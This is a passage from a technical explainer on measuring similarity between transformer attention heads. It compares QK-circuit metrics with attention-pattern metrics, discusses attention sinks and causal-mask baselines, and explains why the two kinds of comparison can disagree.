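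‖W_Q1 W_Q2^T‖_F² / (‖W_Q1 W_Q1^T‖_F ‖W_Q2 W_Q2^T‖_F)

which depends on the directions a head reads and not on the order of its rows. If the rows of each query matrix are orthonormal, it equals PK/d_h. For Procrustes, one can first balance each head's factors so that W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T, and then look for a single d_h by d_h rotation or reflection R that minimises

‖R W_Q1 − W_Q2‖_F² + ‖R W_K1 − W_K2‖_F²

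Using the same R for queries and keys preserves the pairing between them, so the minimum is zero only if the two QK matrices are equal.

### Singular values

A head's singular values show how many pairs of directions it relies on. One large value means a single pair determines most of the score, and a flat spectrum means many pairs contribute. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the d_h by d_h matrix (W_Q W_Q^T)(W_K W_K^T), so they take little compute to find. To classify heads by spectrum, one can divide each head's squared singular values by their mean, make a histogram, and group heads with similar histograms.

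Such a classification does not capture what the heads read, since a head that matches names with names can have the same spectrum as one that matches punctuation with verbs. The classification may also partly sort heads by depth. In GPT-2 small, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* found that QK matrix norms are largest in the first layer and fall with depth, and that singular values are more uniform in middle layers than in early ones.

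The eigenvalues of W_QK itself add some information about pairing. In the example of names and numbers, both heads have singular values 1 and 1, but their nonzero eigenvalues differ. They are 1 and 1 for the first head, which matches each feature with itself, and 1 and −1 for the second.

The table shows each measure for three pairs of toy heads with d_h = 2. In every pair, the first head is W_QK1 from above, with e1 and e2 as the rows of both factors. The second head has either the same factors with their signs reversed, the same features paired differently, or e3 and e4 in place of e1 and e2.

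| Measure | Signs reversed | Different pairing | Different features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of W_Q | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine of W_K | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frobenius cosine of W_QK | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PK, queries and keys (out of 2) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Linear CKA and Procrustes, as applied to GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular values | equal | equal | equal |

Only the Frobenius cosine reaches its maximum for the identical circuits in the first column and is lower for the other two pairs. It does not distinguish heads that pair the same features differently from heads with no features in common. Telling these apart also requires PK.

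### Similarity and composition

A different quantity, the composition score, measures whether one head's output feeds another head. Elhage and colleagues introduced it to find pairs such as a previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it. If head 1 is in an earlier layer than head 2, the score for its effect on head 2's keys is

‖W_QK2 W_OV1‖_F / (‖W_QK2‖_F ‖W_OV1‖_F)

The score for the effect on queries uses W_QK2^T in place of W_QK2, and the score for the effect on values uses W_OV2. The score is high when head 1 writes in directions that head 2 reads strongly. A previous-token head and an induction head can therefore have a high composition score even though they attend to different positions. Two heads in the same layer can have identical QK circuits, but neither can receive the other's output.

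The composition formula is easy to confuse with the Frobenius cosine because both can be applied to two QK matrices. Both then use the product W_QK2^T W_QK1, but the cosine uses its trace and the composition formula uses its norm. For the heads that pair names and numbers differently, this product swaps e1 and e2. Its trace is 0 and its norm is √2, so the Frobenius cosine is 0 and the composition formula gives 0.71. When a head with 64 equal singular values is compared with itself, the composition formula gives only 1/8, rather than 1.

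PK can also measure composition, by comparing the subspace that head 1 writes to with the subspace that head 2 reads for its queries, keys or values. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* did this for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. The rank correlations between PK and the composition score were 0.885 for queries, 0.844 for keys and 0.866 for values. But among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, they were −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186. This difference matters because people usually look only at the highest-scoring pairs. The researchers attribute it to the few large singular values that dominate the composition score.

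### Shared structure across a layer

*Multi-Head Attention*, an early study of what the heads in a layer have in common, applied principal-component analysis to BERT-base, which has 12 heads of dimension 64 in each layer. This analysis finds how few directions capture most of a matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). For individual heads, the query matrix, the key matrix and their product each needed most of the 64 dimensions. Stacking the 12 query matrices or the 12 key matrices did not produce a low-rank matrix either. But when the researchers multiplied the stacked query matrix by the stacked key matrix, a third of the dimensions captured almost all of the energy. They concluded that the heads learn to focus on the same subspaces.

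This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The product of the stacked matrices is the sum of the 12 heads' QK matrices:

W_Q1^T W_K1 + W_Q2^T W_K2 + … + W_Q12^T W_K12

A sum over heads can have few important directions because the heads share them, because a few heads have much larger weights than the rest, or because some contributions cancel. Multiplying matrices also concentrates energy in fewer directions. The top third of the directions holds about 74% of the energy in a large square matrix of independent random numbers, and about 87% in the product of two such matrices. BERT's heads may well share directions, but this analysis can't show how much.

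The same paper then tested sharing more directly, by building it into the model. In its "collaborative" attention, all heads in a layer use one shared query matrix S_Q and one shared key matrix S_K, and head h differs from the others only in a vector of weights m_h:

W_QK(h) = S_Q^T diag(m_h) S_K

A tensor decomposition of the stacked QK matrices converts a trained layer to this form. The conversion can be exact if the shared matrices have as many rows as the original heads had in total, and is approximate if they have fewer. The researchers report making the query and key projections four times smaller with the same accuracy. This is better evidence of redundancy than the principal components are, but it does not show that the original QK matrices were nearly the same, because a model can tolerate small changes to its scores. The scheme needs more arithmetic when the shared dimension is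 large, since every head uses all of it. In one test on 128 tokens, a layer with 256 shared dimensions had 67% of the usual parameters but needed 1.7 times as many operations.

Later models use a simpler form of sharing called grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a key matrix. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as nearly ubiquitous in modern open-source models. It is used to save memory, so its popularity is not evidence that separately trained heads would have learned similar keys.

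### Averaging over distances

In a model with RoPE, a head has a different QK matrix W_QK(t) = W_Q^T R(t) W_K for each distance t. PK is the same at every distance, because R(t) only mixes the rows of W_K and so leaves the key subspace unchanged. This is convenient, but PK therefore cannot detect any difference in how two heads respond to distance.

The Frobenius cosine does vary with t, and there are two ways to combine its values. One can compute a cosine at each distance and average them, or one can treat the whole family of matrices as one long vector and take a single cosine:

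[sum over t of w_t tr(W_QK1(t)^T W_QK2(t))] / √([sum over t of w_t ‖W_QK1(t)‖_F²] [sum over t of w_t ‖W_QK2(t)‖_F²])

The weights w_t set how much each distance counts. The pooled version is usually better, because distances where a head's scores are close to zero have little influence on it. The two heads in the earlier RoPE example detect the same feature, but the first places it in the slowest frequency plane and the second in the fastest. At distance 11, a match adds almost 1 to the first head's score and 0.004 to the second's. The cosine at that distance is still 1, and a simple average would give it full weight. The pooled cosine over the first 1,000 distances, equally weighted, is below 0.003, whereas the cosine at distance 0 is 1.

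It is also reasonable to give every pair of positions equal weight, rather than every distance. A text of n tokens has n − t pairs at distance t, so the weights are then w_t = n − t. Whatever the weights, the maximum distance should be stated with the result, because the slowest plane takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a turn and two heads can look alike over short texts but differ over long ones.

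The calculation remains small. The trace at distance t equals

tr(R(t)^T (W_Q1 W_Q2^T) R(t) (W_K2 W_K1^T))

so one computes the two d_h by d_h products once and reuses them for every distance.

### Choosing a null distribution

Whether a Frobenius cosine of 0.05 or a PK of 8 is high depends on the scores expected of heads that are not especially similar. The easiest comparison is with random weights. When a QK matrix is randomly rotated on both sides, its Frobenius cosine with another QK matrix has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/d, or 0.0013 in GPT-2 small, regardless of the singular values. For PK, the corresponding mean is 5.3 and the standard deviation is 0.11, as given above.

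By this standard, almost all the heads' weights in a trained model are similar. The mean PK across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, for weights of the same type, is 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations above the random mean. Such a result shows that training has given the heads some common structure, but it doesn't distinguish any particular pair. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* cautions against using the random distribution as the null in significance tests, because even the pairing closest to it, value weights with output weights, had a noticeably different spread. The paper recommends a baseline built from the observed weights.

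Ranking two heads among other pairs in their model can show whether they are unusually similar for that model. The comparison pairs should come from the same layer or, if the two heads are in different layers, from layers equally far apart. In GPT-2 small, pairs within a layer usually have a higher PK than pairs in general, and for queries and keys the average within a layer rises with depth. A single threshold for the whole model would therefore mostly select pairs from late layers. However, a layer of 12 heads has only 66 pairs, too few to establish that a value is very rare. Across all 10,296 pairs in the model, a 5% threshold would select about 515 even if nothing were unusual.

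A different null is appropriate for testing whether two heads already known to read from similar subspaces also pair features in the same way. If the second head's QK matrix is U Σ V^T, where U and V contain its query and key directions and Σ its singular values, each sample from this null is U S Σ T V^T, where S and T are new random d_h by d_h rotations. This keeps the subspaces and singular values but randomizes how query directions pair with key directions. If the two heads have identical subspaces, the Frobenius cosine under this null has a standard deviation of 1/d_h, or 0.016 for d_h = 64. A cosine of 0.01 would then be less than one standard deviation above zero, although it would be more than seven under the random-weights null.

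## How is the similarity of two attention patterns measured?

A head has an attention pattern only on a particular text, so comparing heads by their patterns requires running the model on a set of texts. For each text, we record every head's pattern and compute a similarity for each pair of heads. Averaging these similarities over the texts gives a table with one entry per pair, which a clustering algorithm can use to group the heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, too many to compare by eye with tools like those described in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019), so a full comparison needs a numerical measure.

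### Comparing rows or whole matrices

The most common method compares row i of one head's pattern with row i of the other's and averages the results over all rows, so every query token counts equally.

One can also flatten each matrix into a vector and take a single cosine between the two vectors. This gives more influence to rows in which attention is concentrated, because those rows are longer as vectors. Suppose both heads give all their attention to the same token in one row, and in another row each head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, with no token in common. The two row cosines are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The flattened cosine is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, because the spread-out row has a squared length of only 0.01, compared with 1 for the concentrated row.

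Some measures instead treat the pattern as a data table, with query tokens as samples. *On Attention Redundancy* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses three of these: distance correlation, a Procrustes coefficient and canonical correlation. In their usual form, these measures test whether tokens that attend alike in one head also attend alike in the other, not whether the two heads attend to the same tokens. For example, if one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the next one, almost every query token in each head attends to a different token. The distance correlation on a long text is therefore close to 1, even though a given query token almost never attends to the same token in both heads.

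### Cosine, Pearson correlation and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Let p and q be the same row of two heads' patterns. Their cosine similarity is

cos(p, q) = (sum over j of p_j q_j) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

The Pearson correlation is the same formula after subtracting the row's mean weight from every entry. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each row with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = sum over j of p_j log₂(p_j / m_j)

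The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention rows is 0 if they are identical and 1 bit if they give weight to no token in common. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which lower the maximum to 0.693, and others report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance.

| Rows | Cosine | Pearson | Jensen-Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.988 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
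| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.971 | −0.50 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.50 | 1 |

Cosine similarity is high mainly when two rows agree on the largest weights. Pearson correlation is high when they agree on which tokens get more than the average weight, so it distinguishes the two broad rows in the second line, which the other measures score as nearly the same. Pearson correlation is undefined if all the weights in a row are equal. When attention is concentrated and the row is long, the mean weight is tiny, so cosine similarity and Pearson correlation are almost equal.

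Jensen-Shannon divergence depends on how much attention the two heads place differently. A token that gets weight ε from one head and none from the other adds ε/2 bits to the divergence. The same token affects the cosine only through ε², so a large number of small disagreements can add up in the divergence but barely change the cosine.

None of the three measures depends on the order of the tokens, so two heads that attend to different tokens are equally dissimilar whether those tokens are neighbours or at opposite ends of the text.

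### Similar heads in BERT

Early studies mostly used BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns to fill in hidden words. It has no causal mask, so every token can attend to the whole text. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues recorded the patterns of BERT-base's 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. They computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between every pair of heads and drew a two-dimensional map in which the distances match the divergences as closely as possible. The map had several clear clusters, and heads in the same layer were often close together.

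Bian and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven measures on up to 1,000 examples from each of eight language-understanding tasks. They also found that heads in the same or neighbouring layers are more alike than heads in distant ones. The four measures that compare rows gave highly correlated tables, in which the first four layers, the middle six and the last two formed clusters. The three measures that compare whole matrices gave similar results to each other, but they grouped the middle ten layers together.

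Clark and colleagues suggested that this redundancy might come from attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero during training. Bian and colleagues tested this by training BERT models from scratch with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. Attention dropout had less effect than dropout in the rest of the network, so it is probably not the main cause. The overall effect also depended on the measure. As dropout increased, heads became steadily more alike by distance correlation, but by Jensen-Shannon distance they became more alike, then less, then more again.

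*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compares whole layers by finding the most similar head in layer B for each head in layer A, then averaging these similarities. It measures similarity by the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two patterns, by Pearson correlation and by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The average can change if the two layers are swapped, and several heads in layer A can have the same best match. The average also tends to rise with the number of heads in layer B, since each head in layer A has more candidates.

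Wu and colleagues also compared all the heads of two layers at once. They represented each head as a column of attention weights, one for every pair of words, and applied linear CKA to the two sets of columns. Different models looked more alike by best-match Jensen-Shannon similarity than by CKA. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models have some similar heads although their layers differ as a whole. This conclusion is plausible but not well established, because the two measures have different scales and choosing the best match raises only the Jensen-Shannon similarity.

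### Attention sinks

In the first line of the table above, both heads give 90% of their attention to the first token and the remaining 10% to different tokens. Their cosine is still 0.988, because the first token contributes 0.81 to the dot product and the remaining weights could contribute at most 0.01 even if they matched perfectly. Removing the first token and rescaling each row to sum to 1 gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 1 bit.

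Such rows are common in trained models. In BERT the main sink is the separator token, which marks the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that it gets more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention were even. They proposed that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 attends from direct objects to their verbs, but from words other than nouns it attends mostly to the separator. Small changes in the attention to separators also had very little effect on the model's loss from about layer 5 onwards, which supports this explanation.

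Removing the sink makes sense for comparing where two heads attend when they are active, but it discards information about how often or how strongly they act. Suppose one head has the row (0.99, 0.01, 0) and another has (0.1, 0.9, 0), with the first token as the sink. Removing that token and renormalizing turns both rows into (1, 0), so the heads appear identical. But the first head moves almost nothing from the second token, while the other takes most of its output from it.

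An experiment in *How Far Does BERT Look At* (Guan, Leng and colleagues, 2020) suggests that heads' attention to a sink affects the model's performance. The experiment clustered the heads of BERT-large into four types. Heads of one type, about 13% of the total, attend mostly to separators and similar tokens. Setting these heads' attention weights to zero lowered accuracy on a question-answering test only from 82.9% to 81.4%, but replacing their patterns with even attention over the whole text lowered it to 53.2%.

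Rescaling also gives too much weight to rows in which a head is inactive. If a head gives 99.9% of its attention to the sink in most rows, those rescaled rows show only how it distributes the remaining 0.1%, yet each counts as much as one of the few rows where the head is active. Leaving the sink in can instead inflate the similarity. If two heads each attend to a single non-sink token in 5% of the rows, never in the same rows, and otherwise attend only to the sink, their average row cosine is 0.90, entirely because of rows in which neither is active.

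For mostly inactive heads, one can delete the sink's column without rescaling and take the flattened cosine of what remains. Rows with little attention outside the sink then have little influence, and the two heads in the last example have a similarity of 0. Another option is to split the Jensen-Shannon divergence into two parts. If the heads give the sink s and t, and p' and q' are the rescaled rows without it, then

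JS(p, q) = JS((s, 1 − s), (t, 1 − t)) + ½ [(1 − s) KL(p'‖m') + (1 − t) KL(q'‖m')]

where m' is the average of p' and q', weighted by 1 − s and 1 − t. The first part measures disagreement about how much attention goes to the sink, and the second measures disagreement about where the rest goes. For the rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), the whole 0.1 bits is in the second part. For (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0), the divergence is 0.72 bits, all in the first part. Reporting both averages avoids having to choose between keeping the sink and removing it.

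### The causal mask

In a model with a causal mask, the first row of every attention pattern is (1, 0, 0, …), so any two heads agree on that row. The second row has at most two nonzero weights, the third at most three, and so on. Heads therefore look more alike on short texts, even if they have nothing else in common.

Suppose that in each row, two unrelated heads each put all their attention on one token, chosen at random from those the mask allows. They attend to the same token in row i with probability 1/i, so their expected average cosine over n rows is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n. This is 0.29 for 10 tokens, 0.05 for 100 and less than 0.01 for 1,000. If the first token is removed as a sink, the second row has only one token left, so that row becomes the same for every head.

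The effect could matter for one result from Wu and colleagues, who compared patterns on single sentences and found that all the layers of GPT-2 except the lowest were very similar to each other. For a 25-word sentence, the two unrelated heads above would have a cosine of 0.15. The first token is also a sink for many GPT-2 heads, and the formulas Wu and colleagues used do not correct for either effect.

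For heads that spread their attention more widely, the chance level is higher. If one shuffles the weights in row i at random over the allowed tokens, the expected cosine is

1 / (i ‖p‖ ‖q‖)

For two even rows, the chance level is 1. For the rows (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) it is 0.980, so their observed cosine of 0.971 is slightly below chance. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by one minus the chance level gives −0.5, the same as their Pearson correlation. The two calculations agree whenever both rows have the same length as vectors. Row-by-row Pearson correlation therefore corrects for the mask if the first row and the masked positions are left out. If the masked zeros stay in, two unrelated heads that each attend to a single token have an expected correlation of about 0.49 in the second row of a 100-token text, instead of 0.

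Shuffling within rows also destroys sinks and preferences for certain distances, so the similarity of two previous-token heads will be far above this chance level. One can instead test whether two heads respond to the same content by comparing the first head's pattern on one text with the second head's pattern on another text of the same length. This baseline includes similarity due to the mask, any sink at a fixed position and any preferred distance. If two heads are no more similar on the same text than on different texts, their similarity comes from position alone.

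### Comparing features of patterns

The measures so far compare the weights that two heads give to the same tokens. Another approach is to summarise each pattern as a list of features and compare the lists. Two heads can then count as similar because, for example, both produce diagonal lines, even if the lines are at different distances from the main diagonal.

To cluster the heads of BERT-large, Guan and colleagues described each of the 384 heads by 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 question-answering examples. One was the head's attention from each token to itself, four were its attention to particular special tokens and punctuation marks, and 16 were its attention to tokens within successive ranges of distance. The distance features combine both directions, so they cannot distinguish a previous-token head from a next-token head. The researchers grouped the heads into four types, and ten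 repeat clusterings, each based on half of the data, put about 96% of the heads in the same type every time. Three or five types also gave stable clusters, and they chose four partly because people could interpret those types.

*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, an interactive project, applies this approach to several language models at once. It collects attention patterns on varied prompts, computes handcrafted features of each pattern, normalises the features and reduces the number of dimensions with principal-component analysis. Each head is represented by a cloud of points, one for each of its patterns. The project uses the distances between clouds to place the heads in a common space, where users can look for heads with similar patterns.

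A cloud contains more information than an average. A head that attends to the previous token in some texts and to the sink in others has two groups of points, which distinguishes it from a head that always splits its attention between the two. The features can also be compared across models with different tokenizers, whereas comparing patterns token by token requires first merging tokens into words. But the results depend on the choice of features, because two heads that differ only in something the features leave out will have the same cloud.

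Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, train a vision model to learn the features instead. Their model, AP-MAE, treats an attention pattern on 256 tokens as a greyscale image. During training, it receives half of the image's square patches and reconstructs the others. They trained it on 72 million patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They removed the part of the image above the diagonal so that the model isn't rewarded for reproducing the causal mask.

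AP-MAE is trained on the logarithms of attention weights, because without this step the few tokens with high attention dominated the training and the reconstructions were poor. The logarithm makes small weights much more important. After it is applied, the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 is about twice as large as the difference between 0.9 and 0.1, although it has much less effect on the head's output. Within a row, the logarithm of a weight equals the head's score minus a constant, so AP-MAE's input is closer to scores than to ordinary attention weights.

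After training, AP-MAE converts each attention pattern into 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues did this for ten kinds of Java code completion and one task with random tokens, using 10,000 inputs for each. They found diagonal bands, vertical lines and nested squares, which they believe nobody had described before. On random tokens, only a few recognisable structures remained, and the squares disappeared. One diagonal pattern stayed, which suggests that it depends little on meaningful content.

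The learned features carry over fairly well between models. AP-MAE's reconstruction error was 0.0071 to 0.0076 on patterns from the StarCoder2 model it was trained on, and 0.0076 to 0.0101 on patterns from the other two. A classifier given only the patterns could predict whether StarCoder2's completion was correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the completions were correct.

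This does not yet give a measure of similarity between heads. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers clustered each head's patterns separately, so a cluster in one head has no defined relation to a cluster in another. One could compare the 512 numbers directly, as the motifs project does with its features, but AP-MAE sometimes separates patterns that look alike to a person, such as squares of different sizes. It is also unclear how well AP-MAE would work on longer texts or ordinary prose, because the study used only Java code at a fixed length of 256 tokens.

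### Choosing the texts

A comparison of attention patterns can only detect differences that appear on the chosen texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads on a broad sample of text, and reports that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The evidence is earlier work and a few heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, so "rarely" is not a measured frequency. But the examples show several ways a narrow set of texts can mislead.

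Researchers had previously studied one of the heads because it helps the model keep track of line width, by attending from each newline to an earlier one. On broader data, it also attends from the second part to the first when the tokenizer splits a year, such as 1776 into "1" and "776", or a long word, such as "interpretability". On a text full of line breaks but without years or long words, this head could have the same pattern as one that attends only to newlines. Looking at examples of each behaviour was not enough to predict the head's pattern. By trying different years in a fixed sentence, the researchers found that it attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

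Another head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It seems to attend more generally to whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Selecting answers was therefore one instance of a broad behaviour rather than one of several unrelated behaviours.

Repeated random tokens, a common test for induction heads, can also make different heads look the same. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the newline after "dream", because the two words rhyme. A head that matches only identical tokens would not do this, but on repeated random tokens both heads could attend to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token.

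Narrow texts can also make a head's behaviour look simpler than it is. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, a certain head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other cities. The researchers could not find such a clear rule on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to 0.08. Grouping patterns by which words attend to which would miss this connection.

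Bian and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of texts hardly mattered. Their tables of distances between heads were highly correlated across eight tasks, and even sequences of random tokens gave a similar table. They suspected that BERT's special tokens caused this, since these occur in every input and dominate many heads' attention, but did not repeat the analysis without those tokens. If they are right, the two findings are compatible. An average over all rows mostly reflects sinks and positions, which are much the same in any text, while the behaviours in *HeadVis* involve a small share of the rows.

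A broad sample of texts is the best starting point, but a behaviour that occurs in one row out of a thousand will barely affect the average, so a stable average is not evidence that the texts cover everything the heads do. It helps to compute a second average over only the rows where at least one of the two heads gives substantial attention to something other than the sink, and to report different kinds of text separately. Resampling whole texts gives a better estimate of uncertainty than resampling individual rows, because rows from the same text share most of their tokens and are far from independent.

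## Why do the two comparisons disagree?

Suppose two heads in the same layer have QK matrices W_QK1 and W_QK2. Their scores for one pair of positions differ by

x_i^T (W_QK2 − W_QK1) x_j / √d_h

Comparing circuits measures the size of the difference between two heads' query-key matrices. Comparing patterns measures how much that difference changes attention, after the softmax, for the vectors that occur in text. A large difference between the matrices has no effect on the patterns if it leaves the attention scores for those vectors unchanged, while a small difference can change the patterns completely if those vectors make its effect on the scores large. Heads in different layers also receive different vectors, so their patterns can differ even if their matrices are equal.

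Some disagreements, such as those due to row shifts or RoPE, follow from the weights alone. The six mechanisms below depend on the inputs or on the softmax. Heads with different circuits can have the same pattern because of correlated features, unused directions or alternative routes to the same token. Heads with similar circuits can have different patterns because of differences in scale, small weights on large inputs or differences between layers. The examples absorb the factor 1/√d_h into W_QK.

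### Features that always occur together

Let e1 and e2 be perpendicular directions in the residual stream, where e1 stands for "this token is a name" and e2 for "this token starts with a capital letter". One head has W_QK1 = e1 e1^T and another has W_QK2 = e2 e2^T. The Frobenius cosine between the two matrices is 0. The overlap between the heads' query subspaces is also 0, as is the overlap between their key subspaces.

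Suppose that only names in a text have capital letters, and that each token has the two features at equal strength. Three tokens might have the vectors (2, 2), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first head multiplies the first coordinates of the query and the key, and the second head multiplies the second coordinates. From the third position, both heads therefore give the scores (2, 0, 1) and the attention weights (0.665, 0.090, 0.245). Their patterns agree on every text of this kind, of any length.

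The two heads' attention patterns differ on lower-case text. The vectors become (2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the first head's weights stay the same, but the second head's scores are all zero and it gives each token a third of its attention. The patterns also differ on a headline in capitals, because the second head then attends to words that are not names.

Elhage and colleagues compared this problem to the usual difficulty of interpreting a linear model's weights when its input variables are correlated. If two variables always move together, the data cannot determine which of them the model should use, so training can put the weight on either one or split it between them.

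Multiple-choice questions provide a real example of such features. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and found heads that attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer. On an ordinary question, the second option is always labelled B, so a head could find it by its position in the list or by the letter itself. The researchers reduced these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. These dimensions partly represented an item's position in the list. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, position explained only part of the heads' behaviour. The heads probably also respond to something that normally accompanies position.

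Lieberum and colleagues compared heads with a simplified description of them, not with other trained heads. Still, a head that fitted the description exactly could have much the same attention pattern as the real heads on ordinary questions and differ from them only with the random letters.

### Directions that the inputs do not use

The toy head from earlier, which multiplies the first coordinate of the query by the second coordinate of the key, has W_QK1 = e1 e2^T. Let a second head have an extra term:

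W_QK2 = e1 e2^T + 3 e3 e3^T

The Frobenius cosine of the two matrices is 1/√10, or 0.32. The extra term adds 3 a_i a_j to the score, where a_i and a_j are the third coordinates of the query and key vectors. If that coordinate is zero for all text, the two heads always have the same attention pattern.

If the third coordinate is small but not zero, the heads' attention patterns stay close. For example, with the vectors (0, 2, 0), (0, 1, a) and (1, 0, a), the first head's scores from the third position are (2, 1, 0) for any a.

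| Value of a | Second head's scores | Second head's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 0) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) |
| 0.1 | (2, 1.03, 0.03) | (0.659, 0.250, 0.092) |
| 1 | (2, 4, 3) | (0.090, 0.665, 0.245) |

Because a appears in both the query and the key, making it ten times larger makes its effect on the scores a hundred times larger. Two heads can therefore have nearly identical attention patterns on one kind of text and attend mainly to different tokens on another.

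Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues produced this effect on purpose in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types. The only head in the second layer attends mostly to the most recent unclosed bracket. Using 1,000 training strings, they found the directions in which this head's queries and keys varied most and removed all the others. If P is the projection onto the directions they kept, the simplified head has the QK matrix W_Q^T P W_K instead of W_Q^T W_K.

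With only four directions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often differed from it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two heads' attention patterns was also larger on the unfamiliar strings. Friedman and colleagues then simplified single heads in larger models trained on Java code. For one head that resembles an induction head, the simplified model repeated 75% of the original's correct predictions of words that had appeared earlier in the Java code. In other programming languages, this fell to as low as 61%.

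These experiments compare a head with an altered copy of itself, so they do not show how often two trained heads differ in this way. The training data also did use the directions that the researchers removed, though only a little.

Two directions can also each appear in the inputs but never as a query-key pair. Suppose a head would give a high score when one feature is in the query and another is in the key, but the second feature never comes before the first in any text. The part of W_QK that would produce this score then has no effect on the attention pattern. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* suggests that a model might even store such features in similar directions to save space, because they never interfere with each other.

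The same post estimates how many feature pairs matter on ordinary text. For each of layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, it uses trained networks to find 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features, which gives about 69 million combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head. The attention patterns could still be reconstructed accurately after more than 99.9% of these combinations were removed. That figure is inflated because most of the features never became active. Among the active features, the post estimates that 80–90% of the combinations could be removed. Even so, two heads could differ in a large part of what their QK matrices can do without a noticeable difference in their attention patterns.

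Weight decay might remove the unused parts of a circuit during training. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. Every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so the models could learn either to count or to check the nesting. On new strings with equal numbers but wrong nesting, some one-layer models instead judged each string by its first bracket. Only models trained without weight decay did this. They could not have been using this rule on the training data, where it fails on half of the negative examples. Li and colleagues suspect a leftover mechanism from early in training that the models suppress on familiar strings. This evidence is only about the models' outputs, not their QK matrices.

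Li and colleagues also found heads whose attention changed on the new strings. A position is a violation if the string up to that point has more closing than opening brackets. Many heads attended to violations when the last bracket was itself a violation, and to the other positions when it was not. In the new strings the last bracket is never a violation, so under this rule the heads would attend to the other positions, but 25% of them consistently attended to violations. Heads that followed the same rule on familiar strings followed different rules on new ones. The cause could be an unused direction or a pair of correlated features. Many of these heads also belong to different models, so their inputs may differ as well as their weights.

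To look for unused directions, one can take the singular value decomposition of W_QK2 − W_QK1 and measure how much the input vectors vary along its strongest directions. If they hardly vary, the next step is to try texts from other domains. If no text uses those directions, one can feed both heads artificial vectors that do. The attention patterns will then differ, but the difference may never matter in practice.

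### Two routes to the same token

Heads can also find the same token using different information. Head A finds the previous token by position, giving a score of 5 to the position just before the query and 0 to every other position. Head B relies on an earlier head, which copies the identity of the previous token into the residual stream at each position. Head B then gives a score of 5 to any token that matches the copy at the query position and 0 to every other token. The two QK matrices read different directions, so their Frobenius cosine can be 0.

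Both heads attend to the previous token with the same weights as long as no word is repeated. In "the cat saw the dog", they differ at "dog". Head A's scores are (0, 0, 0, 5, 0), so the second "the" gets 97% of its attention. Head B gives any "the" a high score, so its scores are (5, 0, 0, 5, 0) and each "the" gets 49.5%.

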